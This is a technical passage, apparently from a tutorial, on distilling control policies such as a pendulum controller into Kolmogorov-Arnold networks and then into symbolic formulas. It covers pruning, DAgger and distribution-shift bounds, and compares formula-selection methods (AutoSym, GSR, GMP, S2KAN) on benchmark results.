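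The average magnitude can also mislead, because a curve that always returns 2 is large by this measure but contributes only a constant. *KAN 2.0* (2024), which extends the original networks and their software, instead measures how much an edge's output varies. It assigns the output node a score of 1 and works backwards. An edge's score is the score of the node it feeds, multiplied by the ratio of the edge's standard deviation to that node's. An earlier node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. An edge that varies a lot thus gets a low score if it feeds a node that has little effect on later layers. In a regression test on $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, the older measure ranked $x_3$ and $x_4$ above the other two inputs, while the new scores were equal, as the symmetry of the formula requires. The same scores can be used to remove whole inputs.

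Both measures are averages over the recorded states, which is risky in control. If a teacher balances a pole on a cart and keeps the cart near the middle of its track, the table will contain almost no decisions from near the ends, so the edge for the cart's position may look negligible. Pruning that edge would remove the term that brings a drifting cart back. A pruned KAN therefore needs a trial run in the environment as well as a check on held-out rows.

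After pruning, the smaller network needs to be fitted again with the penalty switched off, because the penalty shrinks the useful curves along with the useless ones. The whole procedure is worth repeating with several random seeds, since Liu and colleagues report that an unlucky seed can leave a pruned network larger than necessary. The network can also be made sparse earlier. *KAN 2.0* offers networks that begin with few connections, and *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains a gate for each part of the network along with its curves, so the network becomes sparse during training.

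### What a single layer cannot express

There is a simple test for whether a one-layer KAN, which can only add separate effects, is enough. Every sum $f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$ has a mixed difference of zero:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0$$

because each of $g(1)$, $g(0)$, $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The product $xy$ gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so no choice of curves can reproduce it, however fine the grid.

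The resulting error depends on where the data lie. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The best least-squares curve for $x$ is the average of $xy$ over $y$, which is $x \times 0 = 0$. The best curve for $y$ is zero for the same reason, so the best additive fit explains none of the variance. If $x$ and $y$ instead run from 0 to 1, the best additive fit is $x/2 + y/2 - 1/4$, which explains about 86% of the variance.

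A good teacher keeps the rod upright for most of the episode, so in most rows of the collected data the velocity term in the pendulum formula, $-2.1\,\omega\cos\theta$, is almost the same as $-2.1\,\omega$. A one-layer KAN can therefore achieve a small average error by damping the motion everywhere. But it would then also brake the rod at the bottom of the swing, and the rod might never swing upright.

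The mixed difference can reveal such interactions before a KAN is fitted, since it requires only the teacher's outputs. For the pendulum formula, the angles 0 and $\pi$ and the velocities 0 and 1 give a mixed difference of about 4.2 before clipping, more than twice the torque limit. *KAN 2.0* uses the continuous version of this test, checking whether the second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ is zero. The same check on $\ln|f|$ detects functions that are products of separate factors. The results of the derivative test can vary with the seed and the threshold, because training matches a network's values but does not control its second derivatives. A difference over a sizeable step should be less sensitive to small ripples in the teacher's output.

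One remedy is a second layer, which can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

Two hidden nodes compute $x+y$ and $x-y$, two outer curves square them, and the output node combines the results. This takes a [2,2,1] KAN with six curves, four of them straight lines. A reader has to recognise this trick, and a trained network may use a different one. Liu and colleagues found that their KAN had learned the identity for $2xy$ given earlier.

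The identity can also magnify errors when the inputs have different scales. With $x = 8$ and $y = 0.1$, the two squared terms are about 16.4 and 15.6, and their difference is 0.8. An error of 1% in each curve, in opposite directions, shifts the product by 0.32, or 40%. If $x$ is first divided by 8, the same 1% errors shift the result by 5%.

The other remedy is the multiplication node, which *KAN 2.0* introduced. A layer's edges still feed sums, but some of these sums are multiplied in pairs before they reach the next layer. One such node is enough for $xy$, with a straight line on each of the three edges. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) also adds them, on the grounds that they are simpler to interpret than sums of squares. Multiplication nodes are a good default for control policies when the mixed difference is clearly non-zero, because products like $\omega\cos\theta$ are common in mechanics. Doubling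 one factor and halving the other gives the same product, so the size of a single curve in front of a multiplication node has no meaning on its own.

### When the student leaves the teacher's path

A student can match every recorded decision and still fail. Suppose the pendulum formula is the teacher. Near the top its torque is about $-8.16\,\theta - 2.09\,\omega$, and inserting this into the equation of motion gives

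$$\theta'' \approx -9.5\,\theta - 6.3\,\omega$$

After a short transition, a rod that obeys this equation returns to upright along a line on which $\omega \approx -2.5\,\theta$. On that line the teacher's torque equals $-2.9\,\theta$, so a student that learns the rule $-2.9\,\theta$, with no velocity term, makes no error on these rows. But when this student controls the rod, the equation becomes $\theta'' \approx 15\,\theta - 8.7\,\theta = 6.3\,\theta$, and any departure from the line grows about twelvefold per second until the rod falls. The teacher's data contain few states off the line because the teacher quickly returns the rod to it.

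This is an instance of distribution shift, in which a model's inputs in use differ from those in its training data. In control, the student's own actions cause the shift. A small error takes it to a state that the teacher rarely or never visited, where it has little or no training data, and its next error may be larger.

Fitting a student only to the teacher's own rollouts is known as behavioural cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. An episode lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the student picks a different action from the teacher with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the teacher visits, then

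$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the student makes an average of $T\varepsilon = 2$ errors along the teacher's path. In the worst case, each error affects 200 steps, which gives a bound of 400 affected steps. An episode has only 200 steps, so the guarantee is informative only at error rates below 0.5%.

The bound describes the worst case, but it isn't an artefact of the proof. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input and later has to use its own. The expected number of mistakes there is

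$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12$$

For the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$ this comes to about 76 mistakes, where an error rate of 1% would suggest 2.

A similar problem affects the discounted-return version of the bound, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much. Garrido-Merchán proves that the loss is at most $2R_{\max}\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this equals $200\,R_{\max}$, which is also the largest difference possible between any two policies. A tighter bound weights each disagreement by how much the teacher's action was worth in that state. On the key-and-door puzzle, it was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. The calculation needs exact values for every state, so it is practical only in small finite environments.

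### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a student to the table.
3. Run the student and record the states that it reaches.
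4. Query the teacher for its action in each of these states, and add the new rows to the table.
5. Fit a new student to the whole table, and return to step 3.
6. After the last round, keep the student that does best in validation.

In step 3, the teacher may also take control for a fraction of the steps, which keeps a poorly trained early student from filling the table with irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, with the teacher in control only in the first round, often worked best. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game, where a human supplied the actions, and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied them. Policy extraction is easier in one respect, because the teacher is a network that can label 20,000 new states in moments.

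The corresponding bound measures the error rate on the student's own states. It also assumes that a single wrong action, followed by a return to the teacher's control, adds at most $u$ to the total cost:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon$$

If $u = 1$, the bound on extra cost in the example falls from 400 to 2. But $u$ is this low only if the teacher can recover quickly from the student's errors. If one error can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ may be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 400. A network policy outputs an action in any state, but far from its training data that action may be poor, and DAgger will copy it.

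For DAgger itself, Ross and colleagues prove that one of the students achieves this bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single student in hindsight, averaged over the states from all rounds, so more rounds won't help if no small KAN can imitate the teacher. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). With a small penalty added to the loss, a one-layer KAN with fixed grids and scales can meet the convexity condition because its output is linear in its coefficients, but a deeper KAN generally can't.

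The error rate $\varepsilon$ in these bounds counts disagreements, which works when the policy chooses among a few actions. Two continuous torques almost never agree exactly, so $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1 for any student, and a small mean squared error can't replace it in the bounds. For the pendulum, the bounds show why the states the student visits matter, but they don't give a usable number. The closed-loop tests described later measure how small torque errors grow into position errors.

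With a KAN as the student, each round widens the range of recorded states, so the grids have to be adjusted to cover that range before the next fit. Pruning is safer in the last rounds, when the table includes states where the cart is drifting or the rod is falling. The formula that eventually replaces the KAN will lead to slightly different states again, so a final round should run the formula itself.

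Reported error rates also depend on the states used to measure them. Garrido-Merchán computes the disagreement rate twice for the same student, once over the states that the random teacher visits and once over those that the noise-free teacher visits. Neither rate covers the states the student itself visits, where the error rate can be much higher.

### Policies that resist a simple fit

Many teacher policies output more torque than the motor can deliver, and the simulator clips the excess. If the table holds clipped actions, the data have flat plateaus with sharp corners, which smooth splines round off, so the largest errors lie in a band along the edge of the plateau. Clipping also breaks additivity, because $\mathrm{clip}(g(x)+h(y))$ has a non-zero mixed difference even though $g(x)+h(y)$ is a plain sum. If the table holds unclipped actions, the network uses capacity to distinguish an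 output of 10 from an output of 12, although both produce a torque of 2. A practical compromise is to fit the unclipped values, clip the student's output, and evaluate the clipped result.

Some networks limit their actions smoothly, for example with $a = 2\tanh(z)$. Recording $z$ directly is better than recovering it from $a$, because tiny rounding errors in $a$ near the limit become large errors in $z$. Torques of 1.9990 and 1.9999 correspond to $z \approx 4.1$ and $z \approx 5.3$. A KAN can sometimes find such a limit by itself. In a regression test by Liu and colleagues, one recovered both the $\tanh$ and the fourth powers in $\tanh(5(x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4-1))$.

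With discrete actions, the KAN should be fitted to the policy's scores for the actions rather than to the action numbers. A fit to the numbers can average "left" (0) and "right" (2) into "stay" (1). Only the differences between scores affect the decision, because adding the same function to every score leaves the choice unchanged. With two actions, the KAN therefore needs to fit only the difference between their scores, and the sign of its output gives the decision. If many states lie near the boundary where the sign changes, the KAN can often disagree with the original policy even when its mean squared error is low.

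A formula describes the slanted boundary $\theta + 0.5\,\omega = 0$ more compactly than threshold rules can. Garrido-Merchán proves that rules with $B$ thresholds on each of $d$ inputs need on the order of $B^{d-1}$ clauses to follow such a boundary, or about 1,000 for a cart-pole with four inputs and ten thresholds on each. Agreement with the network is an imperfect target, because the rule lists in the same work copied the networks' decisions well on simple control tasks but earned lower returns than decision trees.

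When the input is the angle $\theta$ itself, a spline need not take the same value at $\pi$ and $-\pi$, so errors concentrate around the hanging position. Using $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ as inputs avoids this but makes the fitted curves ambiguous. Because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, a KAN can add $5x^2$ to both curves, subtract 5 elsewhere, and compute exactly the same torque. Two seeds may then give quite different curves with identical errors.

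Extra inputs can help with angles and products alike. *KAN 2.0* shows this with the formula for relativistic mass, where adding two standard combinations of the variables reduced the network from five edges to two. In the pendulum's case, the inputs $\theta$ and $\omega\cos\theta$ would turn the whole formula into a sum:

$$a \approx -2.09\,(\omega\cos\theta) + \bigl(0.24\sin\theta - 4.20\sin 2\theta\bigr)$$

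This needs only two curves in a single layer, provided the ends of the curve for $\theta$ meet at the bottom. Choosing such inputs requires knowing mechanics and, in this case, already knowing the answer.

When inputs are correlated, the curves change from seed to seed while the error stays about the same. In the relativistic example, one seed used only $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, where $\beta$ is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and another used $\beta$ as well. At low speeds $\gamma$ is nearly $1 + \beta^2/2$, so either can replace the other. *KAN 2.0* settles such cases by setting each edge to zero in turn and retraining. The error was $6.5\times10^{-4}$ with $\gamma$ removed and $2.0\times10^{-6}$ with $\beta$ removed, which favours the formula with $\gamma$.

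In control, the teacher policy often creates the correlation between state variables, as with the line $\omega \approx -2.5\,\theta$. Retraining on the same rows can't separate the two variables, so the dataset needs rows away from the line, which new starting states or DAgger supply.

A policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, may respond to the same observation with different actions depending on what came before. If it pushes with +1 half the time and −1 half the time from identical observations, the fit with the lowest mean squared error is a controller that always outputs 0 and so does nothing, and its error stays at 1 however fine the grid is. Nearly identical rows with very different actions are a sign of this problem. Adding earlier observations to the inputs may solve it. For instance, two successive angles can be used to estimate a velocity that the sensors don't measure.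 If the policy relies on a longer history, the student needs the policy's internal memory as an input and a rule for updating that memory, usually in variables without a physical meaning.

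## Replacing the learned curves with formulas

A pruned KAN still consists of spline curves, so the policy becomes a closed-form expression only when a formula replaces each curve. The usual method fits a formula to each curve separately. This is quick, but several formulas often fit a curve about equally well, and a small error on one curve can grow in later layers. Newer methods test each formula inside the whole network or make formulas part of training. These methods have been tested on regression, forecasting and differential equations, but none of the experiments below converts a control policy.

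### Fitting one curve at a time

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, call the standard procedure AutoSym. It works as follows:

1. Run the recorded states through the KAN and store the inputs that reach each curve, along with the curve's outputs.
2. For every function $g$ in a library, such as the sine, the exponential and the square, find the constants that bring $a\,g(bx+c)+d$ closest to the curve.
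3. Keep the function with the lowest mean squared error or the highest $R^2$, the share of the curve's variance that the formula explains. A penalty for complicated functions is optional.
4. Put the formula in the curve's place.
5. After replacing all the curves, refit the constants of the whole network to the policy's actions and simplify the resulting expression.

The second step is difficult because the constants $b$ and $c$ are inside $g$, so the error can have several local minima as they vary. Liu and colleagues' software searches a grid of values for $b$ and $c$ and finds $a$ and $d$ by linear regression.

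For a small example with made-up numbers, let a curve have the values 1.02, 0.24, 0.01, 0.26 and 0.97 at $x = -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5$ and $1$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, linear regression gives these fits for three functions:

| Formula | $R^2$ | Value at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.989\,x^2 + 0.006$ | 0.998 | 8.9 |
| $-2.170\cos x + 2.165$ | 0.998 | 4.3 |
| $1.057\,\lvert x\rvert - 0.134$ | 0.913 | 3.0 |

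The absolute value fits clearly worse. The square beats the cosine by only 0.0005, and a slightly different spline could reverse their ranking. A search over $b$ would bring the two fits even closer, since a cosine with a small $b$ is almost exactly a parabola near its peak. Yet at $x = 3$, outside the data, one formula gives about twice the value of the other.

### Formulas that agree only on the data

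The same problem arises with $\tanh(x)$ and $\sin(1.414x)/1.414$, with more serious consequences for control. Both power series begin with $x - x^3/3$. At $x = 0.5$ the functions equal 0.462 and 0.459, and between −0.5 and 0.5 either one explains about 99.999% of the other's variance. But at $x = 3$ the tanh function equals 0.995 and the sine function equals −0.63.

Suppose that $x$ is a scaled angular velocity and the policy brakes with a torque of $-2\tanh(x)$. If the recorded velocities all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard procedure could easily choose a sine instead of tanh. If a hard shove then takes $x$ to 3, the torque should be −1.99, but the sine formula gives +1.26 and pushes the rod in the direction it is already moving. The held-out error would still be small if the held-out episodes covered the same narrow range.

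A straight line is also ambiguous, because nearly every smooth function in the library can closely approximate one. For example, $100\sin(x/100)$ differs from $x$ by less than 0.00002 between −1 and 1. A penalty for complicated functions settles such cases sensibly. But Sovrano and colleagues point out that the penalty can also select a simpler, wrong function when functions fit almost equally well, and that its size depends on a manual ranking of the library. They switched it off in their experiments, so their results don't apply directly to conversions that use it.

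Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, the procedure can pick either sine or cosine, because $\cos x = \sin(x + \pi/2)$. For this reason, Sovrano and colleagues don't treat an exact match with a known formula as the only correct result. A useful check is to list every formula whose $R^2$ is close to the best one's and evaluate them all in states slightly outside the data. If the formulas disagree there, comparing them with the teacher's actions can usually show which one to use, provided the states are not far from the teacher's training data.

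### Small errors in the wrong place

A formula that closely fits a curve can still change the network's output substantially, because $R^2$ does not measure how much the rest of the network depends on that curve. Suppose a curve's values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a formula misses them by 0.05. The $R^2$ is still above 0.99. If the next layer applies $\exp(5z)$, the error of 0.05 multiplies the output by $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28. If the next layer is an almost flat line, the same error has no visible effect, so no single $R^2$ threshold suits both cases.

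Replacing an early curve also changes the inputs to later ones. AutoSym fits a formula to a second-layer curve using the sums that the original splines produced. Once formulas replace those splines, the sums change slightly and may fall outside the range where the second-layer formula fits. The final refit of the constants can repair some of this, but it can't change the type of function, such as from a sine back to a hyperbolic tangent.

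### Greedy selection inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues propose choosing each formula by its effect on the whole network's error. They adapt matching pursuit, a method from signal processing that builds an approximation piece by piece and always adds the piece that reduces the remaining error most. Their version, greedy in-context symbolic regression (GSR), starts from a trained KAN:

1. Rank the remaining splines by the importance scores used for pruning, and take the highest.
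2. Save the state of the network, replace this spline with one function from the library, and train the whole network briefly.
3. Measure the network's error on a validation set, then restore the saved state.
4. Repeat the trial for every function in the library, and make the replacement with the lowest error permanent.
5. Recompute the importance scores and continue with the next spline.

The method can therefore reject a function that closely matches its curve in favor of one that works better with the other curves. Each trial also accounts for the formulas chosen so far. But the method is greedy, so it doesn't revisit early choices that look poor after later replacements.

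The main drawback is the amount of computation. With $M$ curves, $K$ functions and $\tau$ training steps per trial, the search takes $MK\tau$ steps. Sovrano and colleagues used 25 functions and 100 steps per trial, or 2,500 steps per curve. At that rate, a [3,5,1] KAN, which has 20 curves, would need 50,000 steps, while their default schedule trains the network itself in about 1,000.

### Gated matching pursuit

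A cheaper variant, gated matching pursuit (GMP), makes most of the selection during training. Every edge starts as a weighted mixture of all the functions in the library:

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\bigl(a_k\,g_k(b_k x + c_k) + d_k\bigr)$$

The weights $\pi_k$ are positive and sum to 1. Training adjusts them together with the constants, so a function gains weight if it reduces the error of the whole network. An entropy penalty favours mixtures dominated by one function.

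The functions in the library can produce outputs of very different sizes, which would make training unstable. GMP therefore passes each output $z$ through $s\,\mathrm{asinh}(z/s)$, which leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones. With $s = 1$, an output of 0.1 stays at about 0.1, while 100 becomes 5.3.

At intervals, GMP discards the functions with the lowest weights on each edge. In the experiments, it cut the list from 25 to 10 and eventually to 5. It then kept the function with the largest weight and ran a short GSR search over the five remaining functions. With these settings, the search takes 500 steps per curve, a fifth as many as the full search.

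### The benchmark behind the 99.8%

Sovrano and colleagues tested both methods on ten physics formulas from the Feynman collection in SRBench, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression. Each task had up to 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points. The networks had one hidden layer, with five addition nodes and two multiplication nodes in the reference setting. They compared five pipelines: AutoSym and GSR, each starting from a spline KAN or a FastKAN, and GMP.

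To measure robustness, they varied one setting at a time. The number of adding nodes ranged from 5 to 100, the strength of the penalty on unneeded edges from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the number of pruning rounds from 1 to 5. This gave 12 runs for each combination of pipeline and formula, three of them at the same reference setting. The table gives the median test errors.

| Formula | AutoSym | GSR | Best pipeline | Its median | Reduction against AutoSym |
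|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.9.18 | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | GSR | 0.000248 | 99.8% |
| I.10.7 | 0.0736 | 0.00238 | FastKAN + GSR | 0.00134 | 98.2% |
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 0.0331 | FastKAN + GSR | 0.0212 | 99.8% |
| I.12.4 | 0.000381 | 0.000141 | GSR | 0.000141 | 63.0% |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 0.643 | GSR | 0.643 | 99.1% |
| I.34.1 | 0.0188 | 0.00272 | FastKAN + GSR | 0.00209 | 88.9% |
| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | FastKAN + AutoSym | 0.00223 | 13.6% |
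| II.6.15b | 0.000222 | 0.000216 | FastKAN + AutoSym | 0.0000670 | 69.8% |
| II.21.32 | 0.00113 | 0.0000325 | GSR | 0.0000325 | 97.1% |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.000672 | FastKAN + AutoSym | 0.0000305 | 85.9% |

The abstract reports a reduction of "up to 99.8%" in median test error. This is the best of ten cases, and it comes from picking the best pipeline for each formula after seeing the results. In the paper's worked example, I.12.1, the best pipeline uses both FastKAN's Gaussian bumps and greedy selection, while AutoSym uses neither. On three other formulas, the best pipeline did not use greedy selection.

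Comparing GSR with AutoSym on the same spline networks better isolates the effect of the selection method. GSR had a lower median error on nine of the ten formulas. It reduced the median error by at least 85% on six of them, but by only 8% on II.6.15a and 3% on II.6.15b. On the tenth formula, II.34.29a, its median error was three times as high as AutoSym's. After correction for multiple comparisons, the best greedy pipeline was significantly better than AutoSym on six formulas.

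Results across random seeds at the reference setting also favor greedy selection. On I.13.4, AutoSym's error over three seeds was 1,310 ± 2,210, while GSR's was 0.74 ± 0.39. A single AutoSym run on such a problem may produce a usable formula or a useless one, depending on the seed.

GMP is less convincing. In the settings sweep, it produced no valid runs on four of the ten formulas. On the other six, its median error was lower than AutoSym's on three and higher on three. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning removed good functions before the weights had settled. A slower schedule might fix this, but they didn't test one.

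The results make a good case for GSR when the network is small enough for its computation to be practical. However, GSR uses far more computation than AutoSym, and the study did not give AutoSym an equal budget, for instance to convert several seeds and keep the best. The tests also measured only prediction error, not how often the settings produced the same formula or the correct one, although a reader of an extracted policy would care about both.

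### Training with formulas from the start

Bagrow and Bongard avoid most of the conversion by making formulas available during training. In their Softly Symbolified KAN (S2KAN), each edge function is a sum of terms from a dictionary. The dictionary contains elementary functions such as $x$, $x^2$ and $1/x$, optional families of sines, cosines and polynomials, and an ordinary spline. Each term has a gate that switches it on or off, with one gate for the whole spline.

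Gradient descent can't train a plain on-off gate, because a tiny change in the gate's setting has no effect until it flips. S2KAN therefore draws each gate's value at random between 0 and 1, from a distribution that often returns exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts the probability that the gate is open. After training, gates with a probability above one half stay open and the others close.

The objective follows the idea of minimum description length, according to which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and its errors. Bagrow and Bongard minimise

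$$\tfrac12\ln(\text{mean squared error}) + \beta\,\frac{k\ln n}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training rows, $k$ the expected number of parameters behind open gates, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. (A tiny constant inside the first logarithm keeps it finite.) An elementary function counts as one parameter. A spline on ten intervals counts as 15, so it has to improve the fit much more to stay.

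With $\beta = 1$ and 800 rows, an extra elementary function lowers the objective if it reduces the squared error by more than about 0.8%. For a spline, the reduction must exceed about 12%. With the 20,000 rows of the earlier pendulum example, these thresholds fall to about 0.05% and 0.7%. The formula assumes that the errors in different rows are independent, and Bagrow and Bongard note that this may not be true for data recorded over time. Rollouts are recorded over time, so a KAN fitted to a policy's decisions would probably need a larger $\beta$ to become equally sparse.

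### Symbolic fidelity

Bagrow and Bongard also define a score for how well a network's curves lend themselves to formulas. First, they set aside curves that hardly matter. A curve counts as active if its variance exceeds 1% of the variance of the sum it feeds, and if it isn't negligible beside the variance of the network's output. An active curve passes if a formula with at most $J$ functions from a declared list satisfies

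$$\text{root-mean-square error of the formula} \le \epsilon \times \text{standard deviation of the curve}$$

which is the same as $R^2 \ge 1 - \epsilon^2$. Symbolic fidelity is the share of active curves that pass. If 14 of 20 active curves do, it is 70%.

The earlier example of $\sin(x)/x$ shows why an accurate KAN can score zero. Its network has one multiplication node with two curves, both taking $x$ as input. The curves $\sin x$ and $1/x$ give the right product, but so do $e^{x/10}\sin x$ and $e^{-x/10}/x$. Multiplying one curve by any function that is never zero and dividing the other by the same function leaves the product unchanged. Ordinary training rewards only the right product, so it does not push the network towards the simple pair.

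With one function allowed per curve and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the standard KAN scored 0% on this task and S2KAN scored 100%. These scores are based on two curves in one training run, so the only other possible score was 50%. S2KAN's dictionary also contained both $\sin x$ and $1/x$. When Bagrow and Bongard removed $1/x$, S2KAN's spline learned that function almost exactly in three of five seeds, while the standard KAN's splines never did.

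The same network's score can vary widely with the list and the tolerance. The table gives median results for four regression datasets, with $\beta = 1$ for S2KAN. The strict score allows one function per curve and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the lenient score allows three functions per curve and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Dataset | Network | Test $R^2$ | Parameters | Strict fidelity | Lenient fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
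| Noise from an aircraft wing section | KAN | 0.911 | 450 | 10.5% | 59.6% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 104 | 22.4% | 91.3% |
| Strength of concrete | KAN | 0.915 | 6,720 | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 76 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Output of a power plant | KAN | 0.932 | 375 | 0.0% | 74.5% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 37 | 35.5% | 92.9% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | KAN | 0.696 | 450 | 0.0% | 33.9% |
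| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 61 | 19.4% | 65.9% |

S2KAN's lead on every dataset and its small size are encouraging, but the scoring can be biased towards it because the list of functions used for scoring overlaps with the dictionary used for training. The score's dependence on the list is clearest on a benchmark task where the network has a single curve and the target is $\sqrt{x}$. The standard KAN fitted the function almost perfectly but scored 0% at the strict tolerance, even with three functions allowed, because the list contained only $x$, $x^2$ and the sine.

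A perfect score can also be meaningless. On $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$, S2KAN networks without a hidden layer closed all their gates, since no sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$ can represent this product. They explained none of the variance but still scored 100%, because a network without active curves receives that score by convention. Reports of symbolic fidelity should therefore include the list, $J$, $\epsilon$, the number of active curves and the prediction error.

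### What the smaller networks lose

Bagrow and Bongard tested the standard KAN and S2KAN on ten standard symbolic regression tasks, each with three network designs. The typical error was within 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of 30 cases for the standard KAN and in 23 for S2KAN. S2KAN trailed the standard KAN most on $\sin(x^2)\cos(x) - 1$ with a multiplication node, where its median $R^2$ was 0.80 and the standard KAN's was 1.00.

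In return, the curves are often more plausible. Concrete gains strength as it cures, but the standard KAN predicted a drop of more than 1 megapascal at some age for 63.5% of the recipes tested, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN. The two methods also differ in their objectives and penalties, so the formulas may not be the only reason for the improvement.

In one S2KAN fitted to predict the strength of concrete, the most important term for age combines a straight line with two waves (sines or cosines). Over the recorded ages, this combination rises and gradually flattens, as expected for concrete strength. The waves don't mean that strength oscillates with age, and the formula doesn't have to keep rising outside that range. Likewise, a wave in a formula extracted from a control policy may only help fit part of a bend in the curve.

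The test closest to a control rollout uses two chaotic systems and feeds each of the network's predictions back as its next input. For a simulated ecosystem of three species, S2KAN with $\beta = 1$ reduced the number of parameters from 405 to 88. Its strict fidelity was 68%, and every curve in the median network met the lenient tolerance. The error of a single prediction rose from 0.00005 to 0.00027, which is still small. But the typical network was no longer chaotic. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, was almost zero, compared with a true value of 0.0081.

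A weaker penalty restored the median exponent to 0.0066, about the standard KAN's value, though the exponent didn't recover with every seed. On the other system, the Ikeda map from optics, S2KAN with $\beta = 1$ had a lower one-step error than the standard KAN and nearly the correct exponent, but one of ten seeds still settled into the wrong long-run behaviour. High symbolic fidelity and a small one-step error don't guarantee the right motion over time, and a controller runs in the same kind of feedback loop.

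### One function per unit

*Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) goes further and forces each unit to use exactly one elementary function. Unlike a unit in an ordinary KAN, each unit first takes a weighted sum of all its inputs and then applies its function to that sum, much like an MLP unit whose nonlinear function is chosen from a list. A reader can therefore no longer plot a separate curve for every input.

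Each unit starts with several candidate sums, each with a mixture of functions. At first, random noise in the mixture weights encourages exploration. A temperature that falls during training and an entropy penalty then concentrate the weights on fewer functions. At the end, every candidate sum gives its top function a weight of 1 and the others 0, and each unit keeps only the candidate whose weights were most concentrated. A last round of training refits the constants, and an optional gate removes whole units.

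On $x^2$, the method found the right answer. It kept one unit with $x$ and one with $x^2$, removed the other two, and had a relative error of 0.00001. The result for

$$\frac{\sin 3x}{1+x^2} + 0.4\cos 5x$$

is less clear. The network selected sines, a cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$, which all occur in the target, but it also selected $x^2$, and all six units stayed active in a nested expression that need not resemble the original. The relative error was 0.8%.

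The choice of functions can change with the data even when the system stays the same. Faroughi and colleagues fitted the motion of a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation, over 20 and then 50 time units. The number of network units using a straight line fell from six to three. Some switches between sine and cosine only reflect a shift of the wave, but such a shift can't explain the drop in straight lines.

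Faroughi and colleagues state in their abstract that the method recovers governing structures. In the oscillator experiment, however, they supplied the form of the equations, used the network to represent the trajectory, and estimated three unknown constants. They recovered two of these almost exactly, while the error in the third, which controls the damping, was about 1% over the short period and 7% over the long one. This is evidence that a network can fit accurately with one-hot selection, but it doesn't show that the selected functions reveal how the system works. A policy extracted in the same way would need separate evidence for that.

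### Choosing formulas for a controller

Of these methods, GSR seems the most sensible starting point for a control policy, because it accepts a trained KAN and tests each formula within the whole network. But its criterion, validation error, would need to change because, like the averages used for pruning, it gives little weight to the rare states in which the controller has to prevent a fall.

A natural extension would be to rank the functions by validation error, run the best few in the simulator, and choose among them by return and agreement with the teacher. For the pendulum, testing five functions for ten episodes each would take 10,000 simulator steps per curve, which is few enough to be practical. Sovrano and colleagues did not test this, and we can't tell from their regression results how often it would change the choice.

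The formulas also depend on the random seed. Converting several KANs fitted to the same decisions with different seeds would show which formulas recur. A function that appears in only one of ten conversions is weak evidence about the policy. States where the formulas give different outputs are good candidates for new queries to the teacher.

### When to leave a spline in place

Bagrow and Bongard tested a version of S2KAN without splines. On the wing-noise and superconductor data, where the full version always kept some splines, leaving them out raised the median error by about 3%, from 2.02 to 2.09 decibels and from 19.5 to 20.1 kelvin. The networks without splines had about a third fewer parameters and usually a higher symbolic fidelity. On the power-plant and concrete data, the full version closed every spline. The two versions had almost equal errors on the power-plant data, and the one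 without splines was slightly more accurate on the concrete data.

A spline is the better choice when every formula in the library noticeably raises the error of the whole network, or when the surviving candidates disagree in states that the controller may reach. It is also safer than a function with a singularity among those states. S2KAN slightly alters some functions to avoid infinite values, for example by computing $1/(x+10^{-8})$ instead of $1/x$, but the output can still be enormous near zero. The second pendulum formula discussed earlier has such a singularity because it divides by $\cos\theta$.

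Sines and polynomials also fit a clipped torque curve badly, and adding more terms produces ripples near its corners. If the clip can't be moved outside the network, a spline with enough grid points near the corners usually describes the curve better.

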